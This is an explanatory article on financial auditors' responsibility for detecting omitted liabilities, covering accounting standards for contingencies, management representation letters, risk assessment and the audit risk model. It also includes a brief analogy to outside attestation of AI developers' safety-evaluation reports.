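# Financial Statement Auditors' Responsibility for Completeness, Its Limits, and What It Offers AI Evaluation

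## Financial audits, omissions and the division of work

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and gives a written opinion on them. Investors, lenders and suppliers rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the company's books themselves. The auditor checks what the accounts contain, such as whether the buildings exist and whether customers owe the sums listed, and also looks for omissions. Leaving out a large debt can mislead a lender as badly as inventing an asset, and the missing debt is often harder for an auditor to find.

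### Financial statements and the rules behind them

Financial statements are a company's formal accounts, usually drawn up once a year. They include a balance sheet (what the company owns and owes on a given date), an income statement (its revenue and expenses over the period), a cash flow statement, and notes that explain the figures and describe matters the figures do not capture. Management (the executives who run the company) prepares them under the board's oversight. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2023), the Irish audit regulator's edition of an international standard, describes them as a structured account of a company's "economic resources or obligations at a point in time", or of the changes in these over a period.

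When management decides what goes into the financial statements, it must follow a reporting framework, which is a set of accounting rules for recording and disclosing a company's affairs. The two best known are IFRS, which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) issues for use in many countries, and US GAAP, which is used in the United States. The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* requires companies to use the accrual basis for everything except cash flow information. This means they record a debt when it meets the definition of a liability, whether or not any cash has moved. If a haulier delivers goods in December and the company pays in February, the company records the cost and the debt in December's accounts, which accountants call accruing the expense.

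The framework also determines what counts as an omission. IAASA defines a misstatement as a difference between what a company reports and what its framework requires, so to show that an item is missing, one must first show that the framework requires it. But IASB also obliges companies to add disclosures beyond the specific requirements when those alone would leave readers unable to understand the effect of a transaction. Where no rule covers a transaction, management must use its judgement to develop an accounting policy, and the resulting statements must still be complete in all material respects.

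### Materiality and reasonable assurance

Auditors look for material misstatements, not every missing euro. A misstatement is material if it is an error or omission large or important enough to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Small errors can be material together even if none is material alone. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, uses the Supreme Court's test. Under its standard *AS 2810*, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

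Whether a misstatement is material depends only partly on its size. The PCAOB gives the example of an illegal payment that is trivial in amount but could lead to a large liability or a serious loss of revenue. A deliberate misstatement can also be material when an accidental one of the same size would not be.

An audit aims for reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor reaches it by gathering enough evidence to reduce audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts, to an acceptably low level. The standards set no percentage for this. IAASA gives several reasons why the risk never falls to zero. Accounts contain estimates on which competent people differ, and readers want the opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. The auditor has no power of search and is not an expert in detecting forged documents.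 Managers may also fail to hand over relevant information, intentionally or not, so the auditor "cannot be certain of the completeness of information" even after performing procedures to obtain all of it.

Missing a material omission therefore does not by itself make an audit bad. But under the same standard, difficulty, time and cost do not justify skipping a procedure that has no alternative.

### Assertions and the missing entry

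When management presents its accounts as fair, it makes several claims about them, some stated and some implied. Auditors call these claims assertions and test each one. PCAOB's *AS 1105* sorts them into five categories. The right-hand column gives illustrative examples.

| Assertion | What management claims | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | Assets and liabilities exist on the given date, and recorded transactions took place in the period | The company books a sale to a customer who ordered nothing |
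| Completeness | The statements include all the transactions and accounts that belong in them | The company owes a supplier money and has no record of the debt |
| Valuation or allocation | Items appear at appropriate amounts | Unsaleable stock stays in the books at full cost |
| Rights and obligations | The company holds or controls the rights to its assets, and the liabilities are its own | The company lists machinery that belongs to a customer |
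| Presentation and disclosure | The statements classify, describe and disclose items properly | A loan due next month appears among the long-term debts |

The international standard on risk assessment, ISA 315, has a longer list, with six assertions for transactions and six for period-end balances, and completeness appears in both sets. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2020), the Australian edition, uses the same wording except that it has "financial report" for "financial statements". Management claims that "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded" and that "all assets, liabilities and equity interests that should have been recorded have been recorded". In both cases, management also claims that the accounts include every related disclosure they should. A missing note about a lawsuit is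 therefore a failure of completeness in the international scheme, whereas an auditor using the American categories would more naturally place it under presentation and disclosure.

Two invoices show why completeness must be treated differently from the other assertions. Suppose a company's financial year ends on 31 December. In December, a carpenter bills it for €5,000, and a bookkeeper mistakenly enters €50,000 in the ledger, the company's running record of its transactions. A haulier bills it for €60,000 the same month, but the invoice goes into a drawer and nobody enters it.

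The carpenter's invoice, entered with an extra zero, makes the company's debts look €45,000 too high. An auditor who picks that entry in the ledger and asks for the invoice will see the error. Even a wholly invented entry would appear in the ledger, and the company would have to produce papers for it. The haulier's invoice was never entered, which makes the debts look €60,000 too low, and an auditor could check every entry in the ledger against its invoice without discovering the omission. The books still balance because double-entry bookkeeping would have recorded the invoice as both an expense and a debt, and the company left out both.

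A bigger sample does not solve this problem. According to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and has to select from a source in which the omitted items would appear, such as the payments a company makes after its year end. ACCA, the professional accountancy body, teaches its students that an auditor works back from the ledger to customers' orders to test whether recorded sales occurred, and forward from the orders to the ledger to test whether the ledger is complete.

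Debts can be missing from a company's accounts through carelessness, or because the company has a motive to leave them out. AUASB describes a company that intends to show its accounts to lenders, which gives it a motive to overstate its assets and revenue and understate its liabilities and expenses. An unrecorded liability is an obligation that existed at the balance sheet date but is missing from the books. It makes such a company look safer to lend to, and also more profitable if the matching expense is missing too.

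### Who does what

Management is responsible for the completeness of the accounts. A note in PCAOB's *AS 1000* makes management responsible for the financial statements, including their preparation, and the auditor responsible for expressing an opinion on them. According to IAASA, an audit can proceed only if management accepts that it must prepare the statements according to the framework and maintain whatever internal controls it needs to keep them free of material misstatement. It must also agree to give the auditor all the relevant information it is aware of, anything further the auditor asks for, and unrestricted access to staff. Management later confirms much of this in a signed letter, known as its written representations. The audit does not relieve management of these duties.

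The auditor decides what evidence to collect. The PCAOB lets the auditor choose whether to examine every item in an account, select particular items, or draw a sample. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself. If the company supplies a list for the auditor to work from, the auditor must test whether the list is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure this. The auditor generally gives more weight to evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company than to evidence from inside it.

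These rules would achieve little if the auditor answered to management, so the PCAOB requires independence "both in fact and in appearance". It also tells auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. If management refuses to confirm something in writing, the refusal itself counts as evidence. An auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence must qualify the opinion, decline to give one or resign.

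The arrangement still leaves the auditor relying on managers, who know the business better and so are best placed to notice a gap in the accounts, but who sometimes made the gap themselves. Choosing evidence independently reduces this reliance but does not end it. IAASA acknowledges this problem in its list of areas where the limits of an audit matter most, which includes fraud by senior managers and the completeness of related party transactions. Related party transactions are dealings with people or firms close to the company, such as a business owned by one of its directors.

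### Withheld, overlooked and unforeseen items

Omissions differ in what the company knew, or could have known, when it drew up its accounts.

A withheld item is one that somebody knew about and left out. For example, a company might borrow €8 million from a director's relative, and the finance director might hide the contract from the accounting staff and the auditor. PCAOB's *AS 2401* distinguishes fraud from error by whether the underlying act was intentional, and it counts the intentional omission of transactions as a form of fraudulent reporting. The people responsible usually also try to hide what they did. They may withhold or forge documents, or agree on a false explanation, so a procedure that works well for catching errors may fail to catch fraud.

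An overlooked item is one that the company could have found but did not look for. Examples are the haulier's invoice and a delivery that arrives in December but is billed in January, when nobody accrues the cost. No one is hiding anything, and checking the warehouse's delivery log would have revealed the debt.

An unforeseen item could not have been found when the accounts were signed. Suppose a company sells a floor sealant that all the available research treats as harmless, and three years later doctors link it to lung disease and customers sue. When management signed the earlier accounts, nobody had information that could have supported an entry for those claims.

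Standard-setters draw the same distinctions without using these three names. PCAOB separates withheld items from overlooked ones by intent, and IASB separates both from unforeseen ones. Under IASB's rules, an omission from past accounts is an error only if the company misused, or failed to use, reliable information that was available when management authorised the accounts and that the company could reasonably have obtained. The concealed loan and the haulier's invoice meet that test, and the sealant claims do not. A company that discovers a material error of this sort must normally restate its earlier figures. In a response to concerns about hindsight, published by its parent body, the IFRS Foundation, IASB says that restatement does not rely on hindsight because the test covers only information that was available at the time.

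The distinction affects what people can expect of an auditor. Reasonable assurance extends to material misstatements from fraud or error, so the audit covers both withheld and overlooked items. An unforeseen claim, however, leaves the accounts correct under the accounting framework, so there is no misstatement for the auditor to detect.

In practice the lines can be hard to draw. The PCAOB concedes that intent is difficult to determine. A missing contract may have been hidden or misfiled, and managers can persuade themselves that keeping a loan off the books is merely an aggressive reading of complicated rules. Whether a problem counts as unforeseen depends on how much searching was reasonable. If two little-known trials had reported lung damage before the sealant maker's year end, its lawyers and its customers' lawyers would disagree about whether the company should have read them.

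### Omissions in AI evaluation

A similar question arises when developers of advanced AI systems report on their own safety tests. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer's staff set the model related tasks, score the results and judge whether the model needs stronger safeguards. In AI evaluation attestation, an outside party examines the developer's claims about such tests and issues a formal conclusion on them, as an auditor does on accounts. Outside reviewers of AI models already do parts of this work. A reviewer with access can check a reported test much as an auditor checks the carpenter's invoice, by asking for the records or running the test again. The reviewer has no such starting point for a test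 that the developer ran and kept out of its report, a known risk that nobody tested, or an ability that no one had yet thought of. These correspond to the withheld, the overlooked and the unforeseen in a financial audit. But an auditor has the large advantage of a reporting framework to compare the accounts against. No framework lists every risk that an AI developer should test for, so a reviewer who suspects a gap must first make the case that the missing test belonged in the report.

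## Management's duty to report everything and its written statement that it has

The reporting framework determines whether a debt left out of the accounts counts as missing. An ordinary bill is easy to judge, because once the haulier has delivered the goods, the company owes the money. Lawsuits, product guarantees and polluted land are harder, because at the year end nobody knows how much the company will have to pay, or whether it will have to pay at all. Accounting standards therefore set tests for which uncertain debts a company must record, which it need only describe in a note, and which it may leave out.

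### Tests for an uncertain debt

Companies that report under IFRS apply IASB's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*. A provision is a liability of uncertain timing or amount, and a company must record one when three conditions hold:

- The company has a present obligation because of a past event. The obligation may be legal, or it may be "constructive", meaning that the company's own conduct has led others to expect that it will pay.
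- The company will probably have to give up money or other resources to settle the obligation. "Probable" here means more likely than not.
- The company can make a reliable estimate of the amount.

Because the obligation must come from a past event, companies leave much bad news about the future out of their accounts. A company that has unlawfully polluted a river must pay for the clean-up whatever it does next, so it records the cost. If a company will need smoke filters to keep running a factory legally, it records nothing yet, because it could change its production method instead. Companies are also not allowed to record expected future operating losses.

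Companies can seldom leave a debt unrecorded on the grounds that they cannot estimate it, since the IASB expects a good enough estimate in all but "extremely rare cases". They also cannot dismiss a large number of small risks one by one. If a company has sold 50,000 kettles under guarantee, any single kettle will probably never come back, but the company can expect some returns. It must therefore judge the guarantees as a class and record a provision for the whole.

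An obligation that fails these tests may still be a contingent liability, such as a legal claim that the company will probably defeat. The company does not record it, but describes it in the notes and, where practicable, estimates its financial effect. It can omit the note only if the chance of having to pay is remote. The company must keep reassessing the liability and record a provision if payment becomes probable.

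The American rules are similar. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US GAAP, set them out in its Statement No. 5, and PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975) reprints the main passages. A company records a loss if it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If the loss is only "reasonably possible", or is probable but cannot be reasonably estimated, the company discloses it in a note. FASB defined "probable" as likely to occur, "remote" as having a slight chance of occurring, and "reasonably possible" as anything in between.

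These definitions remain in US accounting rules, in ASC 450-20. The accounting firm KPMG notes in *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025) that the section attaches no percentages to them. KPMG interprets the American "probable" as a high likelihood, and therefore a stricter test than the "more likely than not" of IFRS.

### One lawsuit at three probabilities

Suppose a building firm's scaffold collapses onto a bakery in October, and the bakery sues for €2 million. The firm blames a delivery van that hit the scaffold. No court will hear the case until the firm has published its accounts for the year to 31 December. If the firm loses, its lawyers expect it to pay the full amount.

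| Chance that the firm loses | IFRS | US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Record a €2 million provision | Probably disclose the claim in a note without recording it, because 60% may fall short of "likely" |
| 30% | Disclose the claim in a note | Disclose the claim in a note |
| 3% | Report nothing | Report nothing |

At 60%, leaving the €2 million off the balance sheet is an error under IFRS but may be correct under US GAAP. At 90%, the firm would have to record it under either framework. At 3%, the accounts are complete without any mention of the lawsuit, even though the firm and its auditor both know about it.

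One dispute can also fall into two categories. In FASB's example, a company in a tax case will probably have to pay $2 million and might have to pay $8 million more, depending on how the court interprets another point. The company records the $2 million and discloses the $8 million if that further loss is reasonably possible.

The date of the accident, rather than the lawsuit, determines which accounts the claim belongs in. If the scaffold fell on 28 December and the bakery sued in February, the claim would belong in December's accounts, provided the firm had not yet issued them. If the scaffold fell on 3 January, the firm could not record the loss in those accounts, although it might have to mention the accident to avoid misleading readers.

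The probability is the hardest part to check, because management estimates it. If the building firm's managers persuade themselves that the chance of losing is 45% rather than 60%, the €2 million moves from the IFRS balance sheet into a note. If they get the estimate down to 3%, the amount drops out of the financial statements altogether. Losing the case later would not prove the estimate wrong, because unlikely outcomes sometimes happen.

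An auditor can still test the estimate against evidence. PCAOB's reprint of the FASB rules lists the progress of the case, the views of lawyers, experience with similar cases at this company and others, and whether management intends to fight or settle. Auditors usually write to the company's lawyers as part of this work. An offer to settle is particularly strong evidence. Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees* treats such an offer as creating a presumption extremely difficult to overcome, even if the company later withdraws the offer.

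According to Deloitte, staff at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) often challenge companies that record a large liability without having disclosed the possible loss in earlier filings. A loss seldom goes from remote to probable suddenly, so the omission suggests that management knew of the risk and didn't report it.

### What companies may know and leave out

The rules sometimes allow management to stay silent about a risk it knows of. Under the PCAOB excerpts, a company that suspects it has infringed another firm's patent need not record or disclose anything if the owner shows no sign of having noticed and management judges that the owner will probably not bring a claim. This silence is not an omission in the accounting sense, even if an investor might have wanted to know about the risk. IAS 37 has no matching exemption for claims that nobody has made yet.

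The IASB allows a company to withhold details in "extremely rare cases" where disclosing them would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute. The company must still disclose the general nature of the dispute and tell readers that it has withheld information and why.

FASB tried twice to make companies disclose more about lawsuits. According to Above the Law's *Inside Straight* (2011), a column on a legal news site, corporate officers thought the 2010 draft would force them to tell plaintiffs how much they expected to lose. The draft would also have required disclosure of some claims with only a remote chance of success. FASB dropped the project in 2012. The companies had reason to object, because a bakery that knows its opponent has set aside €2 million is unlikely to settle for €1 million. But this secrecy also leaves investors dependent on an estimate they cannot see.

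### Proposed changes to IAS 37

The IASB is revising IAS 37, but the tests above remain in force. It published its proposals in November 2024 and was still redeliberating them on 18 November 2026 (IASB, 2026). The proposals would split the present-obligation test into three conditions, specify which costs a provision should include, and require a risk-free interest rate for converting distant payments into today's money. They would keep the "more likely than not" test, so the building firm would probably account for its lawsuit the same way.

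According to IFRS Foundation's *Provisions—Targeted Improvements* (2026), companies would have to record some provisions earlier than they do now. Levies, which governments charge businesses such as banks, caused the most argument. Some respondents, mainly European, objected to the draft because it would have made companies record certain annual levies before the year in question began. IASB's *Plan for completing redeliberations* (2026) sets out a tentative replacement under which companies would record every recurring levy in its own year.

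A levy that is correctly left out of interim or annual accounts today could therefore be an omission under the new rules, even if the facts are the same. The IASB has also tentatively decided that companies should apply the amendments to past periods, with two exceptions.

### Records, access and personal certifications

Management can report only the debts that its staff have recorded. Since 1977, American law has required listed companies to keep records that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. They must also maintain internal controls that give reasonable assurance that staff record transactions properly. For the haulier's invoice, a suitable control might be to compare the warehouse's delivery log with the bills in the ledger each month.

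The auditor needs to see all of these records. PCAOB's *AI 28 ARM Amendment* confirms that management must state in writing that it has made all financial records available, and that no materiality limit applies to this statement. Managers therefore cannot withhold a ledger on the grounds that its sums are too small to matter. If they could, they would be deciding for the auditor which omissions were worth looking for.

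Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, added a requirement that the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company each personally certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, and that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in those controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

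Section 906 requires a further certification, with criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the officer acts wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years.

Executives make these certifications to investors, while the SEC's Rule 13b2-2 covers what they tell the auditor. It bars directors and officers from making materially false or misleading statements to the auditor, and from leaving out a material fact when the omission makes their other statements misleading. For example, if the auditor asks about borrowing, the finance director who hid the €8 million that the company borrowed from a director's relative would break the rule by describing only the bank loans, even if that description is accurate.

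Rule 13b2-2 also forbids directors, officers and anyone acting under their direction from coercing, manipulating or misleading the auditor. It applies if they knew, or should have known, that their actions, if successful, could make the accounts materially misleading. An assistant who removes the loan contract from a file on the finance director's instructions could therefore be liable.

### The representation letter

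Management signs its written representations, often called the representation letter, at the end of the audit. ISA 580 governs them internationally, and AS 2805 governs them in audits of companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB took AS 2805 from its older standard, *AU Section 333 Management Representations*.

The managers with overall responsibility for financial and operating matters, normally the chief executive and chief financial officer, sign the letter. They must know about the matters it covers, either directly or through others in the company. They give it the same date as the auditor's report, because something that happens after the year end may still require a change to the accounts. New managers must sign for every period in the auditor's report, including those before they joined. The auditor may also want separate letters from others, such as whoever keeps the minutes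 of board meetings.

Several of the statements concern completeness. Under the American standard, management confirms that it has made available:

- all financial records and related data;
- the names of all related parties, and all relationships and transactions with them;
- complete minutes of the meetings of shareholders, directors and board committees.

Management also confirms that it has no unrecorded transactions and that it has disclosed any side agreements, written or oral, to the auditor. In the PCAOB's sample letter, part of this reads "There are no material transactions that have not been properly recorded". Under ISA 580, management confirms that it has recorded all transactions and reflected them in the accounts, and that it has given the auditor all the relevant information and access it agreed to give.

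In the American letter, management also states that there are no other liabilities or possible losses that FASB's rules would require it to record or disclose. It makes a similar statement about claims that nobody has brought yet but that the company's lawyer considers probable. Management lists any exceptions in the letter. The building firm's executives would thus be confirming their judgement about the bakery's lawsuit as well as its existence.

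Management and the auditor may agree to limit many of the letter's statements to material matters, but not those about access to records or about what management knows of fraud by its own members. The whole letter is qualified by the phrase "to the best of our knowledge and belief", so it amounts to a statement that the signatories know of no omission rather than a guarantee that there is none.

If management refuses to sign, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion. PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment* (2017) treats a refusal as a scope limitation, a restriction that keeps the auditor from obtaining needed evidence. The limitation is ordinarily serious enough for the auditor to disclaim an opinion (decline to give one) or withdraw from the audit. A qualified opinion, which is clean except for a stated matter, may be enough, depending on what management refused to confirm and why. The auditor must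 also reconsider how far to trust management's other statements. ISA 580 leaves less room for judgement, because the auditor must disclaim if management will not confirm that it has recorded all transactions and provided the agreed information.

Management's written statement does not make up for restricting the auditor's work. If managers confirm in writing that a warehouse has no unpaid bills but refuse to let the auditor see its delivery records, the PCAOB still treats the refusal as a scope limitation when the amounts are material.

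### Why the letter cannot replace testing

Under PCAOB's AS 1105, asking staff is never enough by itself, including to support a conclusion about whether a control works. A representation letter is in effect a signed set of answers to the auditor's questions. Signing makes the answers more formal, but they still come from the people whose accounts the auditor is checking. Under ISA 580, the letter is necessary evidence but likewise never sufficient on its own.

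In the 1980s American auditors were less sure that this held for completeness. In the *Journal of Accountancy*, Whittington, Zulinski and Ledwith (1983) described differing views on how to satisfy the completeness assertion in a typical audit. An omitted item leaves no ledger entry to start from, so auditors were tempted to accept management's word, especially if the company's controls looked good.

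The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote the country's auditing standards in the 1980s. Its official interpretation of April 1986 said that management's written representations and an assessment of control risk together "do not constitute sufficient audit evidence" of completeness, according to the text in the PCAOB's archive. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls will fail to prevent or catch a misstatement. Where omissions could be material, the auditor had to test for them directly. The AICPA named two ways to do this, which were comparing figures that ought to move together and examining records related to the account.

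The AICPA still saw value in controls, citing casinos and charities that collect cash. If a volunteer pockets a donation before anyone records it, there may be no later document showing that the money existed. In such cases, the auditor may be unable to reduce the risk enough without relying on controls such as having two people open each collection box. Good controls could also reduce direct testing elsewhere.

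The PCAOB deleted the interpretation for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2010, when it introduced new standards on risk and evidence. Auditors of listed American companies can therefore no longer cite it as a current rule. Its main point remains in AS 1105 and in AS 2805, under which written representations complement other audit procedures but do not replace them. If other evidence contradicts those representations, the auditor must investigate and consider whether management's other statements are still reliable.

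### Is the letter only a formality?

The letter can look like paperwork because much of its wording comes from a template and managers sign it near the end of the audit, when everyone wants to finish. It also does little to uncover omissions. The finance director who hid the €8 million loan has already deceived the auditor and would presumably sign another false statement. An honest chief executive who has never heard of the haulier's invoice can sign in good faith, and so can one whose company sells a floor sealant that nobody yet knows to be harmful.

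The letter is useful mainly after an omission comes to light. A finance director who had not signed one might say that nobody had asked about loans from directors' relatives, or that the accounting staff were responsible for listing them. If there is a letter, investigators have a dated statement, signed by the finance director, that the company had disclosed all its related party transactions. If the statement was knowingly false, it can support a case under Rule 13b2-2, and it helps the auditor show that management withheld the information.

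The letter may also help before anyone signs it. A chief executive who must vouch for the whole company has a reason to ask division heads what they have left out, and many large companies have division heads sign similar statements first. Specific questions help because a manager willing to sign a vague assurance may hesitate to deny in writing that a particular side agreement exists. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has similarly asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of assurances.

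But a signature does not prove what the signer knew. After the accounting fraud at HealthSouth, an American hospital company, its former chief financial officer Weston Smith pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges that included falsely certifying its accounts. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had also certified them, but said that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him. Prosecutors could easily show that he had signed, but they also had to prove that he knew the accounts were false, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

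## How auditors decide where something may be missing

Auditors have to search for missing debts because they cannot rely on a signed letter to find the haulier's invoice in the drawer. They do not have time to read every contract and email in a company, so before choosing any tests, they work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. They call this risk assessment.

Outside the United States, most auditors follow ISA 315 (Revised 2019) or a national version of it. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the PCAOB's equivalent standard, *AS 2110*. Both cover every kind of misstatement, from inflated sales to omitted debts.

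Suppose the company that lost the haulier's invoice makes garden furniture. It replaced its purchasing software in November, two experienced bookkeepers left that month, and it hopes to borrow from a bank in the spring. Each of these facts makes it more likely that debts are missing from its accounts, but the auditor first has to find out these facts.

### Learning the business, the rules and the controls

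The auditor begins by learning how the company works. Under the AUASB's edition of ISA 315, this means asking questions, comparing figures that should be related, observing operations and inspecting documents. The auditor also questions people outside the finance department. In-house lawyers may know about lawsuits and guarantees, and sales staff may know that contract terms have changed. At the furniture maker, a warehouse worker might mention that timber often arrives weeks before the bill.

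The auditor also studies the reporting framework and the company's accounting policies. The PCAOB tells auditors to form their own expectations of what the accounts need to disclose, so that they can find omitted disclosures. If the furniture maker's draft accounts lack a note on product guarantees, an auditor who has already worked out that one is needed will notice, while an auditor who only reads the draft could easily miss the gap.

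Some clues lie outside the accounting records. The PCAOB requires auditors to read the employment and pay contracts of a company's executives, and to consider reading the company's press releases and listening to its calls with investors. For example, a press release announcing a ten-year guarantee on the furniture maker's benches could alert auditors to an obligation that the bookkeepers may not have recorded.

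The auditor then examines the company's controls by tracing how information about a purchase gets from the warehouse to the ledger, identifying the important checks along the way, and finding out whether they are well designed and in use.

The auditor must also understand how management looks for risks, which may include how it considers the possibility of unrecorded transactions. If the auditor finds a risk that management missed, AUASB requires the auditor to decide whether the company's process should have caught it and, if so, to find out why it did not. For example, if the furniture maker's managers never considered that invoices could get lost during the change of software, the auditor would have reason to wonder what else they had overlooked.

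The auditor must not design this work in a way that favours evidence supporting management's claims, but the standard does not require a search for every possible source of information.

### Asking what could go wrong

The senior members of the audit team then discuss where the accounts could be wrong. The PCAOB suggests that auditors ask "what could go wrong?" about each important account or disclosure. For the furniture maker's trade payables, the money it owes its suppliers, the answers depend on the assertion. The company might list a debt that it has already paid, or enter a debt at the wrong amount. It might also fail to record a debt because staff lost the invoice when they changed software, nobody accrued the cost of a delivery in late December, or a director signed a contract without telling the accounts department.

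The auditor considers a risk further if there is a reasonable possibility that a misstatement will occur and be material. At this point the auditor ignores any controls that might prevent it. An assertion with such a risk is a "relevant assertion", and an account or disclosure with at least one relevant assertion is "significant". These labels largely determine what the auditor tests.

An account with a small balance can still be significant, because the PCAOB's definition requires the auditor to consider the risks of both overstatement and understatement. If the furniture maker normally owes its suppliers €400,000 in December and this year's books show €90,000, invoices may be missing.

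Software can help auditors notice such things. The AUASB gives the example of a payroll account that has a zero balance at year end but turns out to contain many entries that cancel each other out. The account also contains expense payments to managers, which the company may have to disclose.

Some risks, such as chaotic records or dishonest managers, affect the accounts as a whole. The auditor may respond by assigning more experienced staff or doing more of the work at year end. In extreme cases, it may conclude that it cannot do the audit.

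### Rating the risk

Inherent risk is how prone an assertion is to material misstatement before the auditor takes any controls into account. Under ISA 315, the auditor rates it on a "spectrum of inherent risk" by how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. The standard names five main factors that raise the risk, and the table gives examples of how each could lead to a missing debt.

| Inherent risk factor | How a debt might go missing |
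|---|---|
| Complexity | The company finances a factory through a separate legal entity, and staff misunderstand the rules on whose accounts the debt belongs in |
| Subjectivity | Managers have to judge whether a vague promise to customers has created an obligation |
| Change | The company installs new purchasing software or loses experienced bookkeepers |
| Uncertainty | A court has not yet ruled on a claim against the company |
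| Susceptibility to management bias or fraud | A director's relative lends the company money, and managers want the books to show less debt |

A risk can rate highly without being both likely and large. In one of AUASB's examples, theft makes it quite likely that a supermarket's cash figure is wrong, but its shops hold so little cash that the auditor would probably not rate the risk near the top. The risk of a hidden guarantee of another company's €30 million loan could rate highly even if the auditor thought the guarantee was unlikely to exist.

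Risks close to the upper end of the spectrum are "significant risks". The auditor must examine the controls over them and perform tests aimed specifically at them. There is no fixed cut-off, and the upper end can differ between companies and from year to year. The PCAOB, which does not use a spectrum, defines a significant risk as one that needs "special audit consideration" because of its nature or because of its likelihood and possible size.

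The furniture maker's auditor could reasonably treat missing payables as a significant risk because of the new software, the departed bookkeepers and the planned bank loan. Another competent auditor might rate the risk a little lower because most of the company's purchases are small and routine.

### The stand-back check

ISA 315 then requires the auditor to return to the accounts and disclosures that are material but in which it has found no risk of material misstatement, and to check whether that conclusion still holds. This step is often called the stand-back check. The AUASB gives the example of a note on executives' pay, which is material because readers care about it, even if the auditor has no particular reason to think it wrong.

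At the furniture maker, the auditor might at first put the note on product guarantees in this group because few customers claim. On a second look, the auditor remembers that the company extended its guarantee from five years to ten in June. Past claims may therefore be a poor guide to future ones, and the company may have set aside too little. The auditor would then treat the guarantees as a significant account and plan tests for them.

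The check works best for items that the auditor has already noticed and dismissed. It is less likely to reveal a debt that appears nowhere in the accounts, because there is no balance or note to make the auditor look again. The auditor's own list of expected disclosures gives some protection against this. AS 2110 has no separate check of this kind, although both sets of standards require auditors to revise their risk assessment when new evidence contradicts it.

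### The audit risk model

The auditor uses the risk ratings to decide how strong the evidence needs to be. PCAOB's *AS 1101* describes audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts, as depending on inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own procedures will miss a material misstatement. The PCAOB gives no equation, but students usually learn one. aCOWtancy's *ACCA AA Syllabus B. Planning And Risk Assessment*, a set of study notes for accountancy exams, multiplies the three:

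**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Inherent risk and control risk depend on the company, so the auditor can only assess them. The auditor can lower detection risk by choosing better tests, doing more of them, or doing them closer to the year end. Rearranging the formula shows how much detection risk the auditor can accept:

**detection risk = audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)**

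Suppose the auditor wants no more than a 5% risk of missing a material omission from the furniture maker's payables.

| The auditor's judgement | Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions are likely, but the controls catch half of them | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 12.5% |
| Omissions are likely, and the auditor does not rely on the controls | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.05 ÷ 0.80 = 6.25% |
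| The auditor assumes the worst on both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 ÷ 1.00 = 5% |

The first row means that, of 1,000 companies like this one, 800 would have a material omission in their payables without controls. The controls catch and correct 400 of these. If the auditor's tests miss 12.5% of the remaining 400, then 50 companies, or 5% of the 1,000, will publish accounts with a material omission.

The auditor would find nothing missing at the 50 companies with an undetected omission and the 600 with none left to find. So if the tests find nothing, the chance that a material omission remains is 50 in 650, or nearly 8%, rather than 5%.

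The auditor also needs evidence for the control risk of 0.5. If the furniture maker compares its warehouse delivery log with the ledger each month, the auditor must test whether staff did this properly throughout the period. Without this evidence, the auditor must assess control risk at the maximum of 1.0. Finding no missing invoices does not show that the control works. If the auditor assumed 0.5 but the comparison had caught nothing, the audit risk would be 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.125, or 10%, which is twice the target.

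These figures are judgements, because nobody can audit 1,000 copies of the same company. The company cannot supply a reliable failure rate either, since it does not know how many debts it has failed to record. The PCAOB asks only for an "appropriately low level" of audit risk, and AUASB lets auditors sort risks into categories instead of assigning numbers. The 5% target became a convention after an appendix to SAS 39, a 1981 American standard on sampling, used it as an illustration.

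Auditors enter 1.0 for both inherent risk and control risk, as in the bottom row of the table, when they lack the evidence to justify lower figures. Entering 1.0 makes them do the most work, but it doesn't mean they believe a material omission is certain. Auditors should not read the numbers literally, because if both risks were really 1.0, every company would have a material omission and a test that found nothing would always be wrong.

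Multiplying the risks also treats them as more independent than they may be. A finance director who wants to hide a loan makes an omission more likely, can bypass the company's controls, and can lie to the auditor. But the model is still useful for planning, because it calls for stronger evidence where the risk is higher or the controls are weaker.

### The minimum amount of testing

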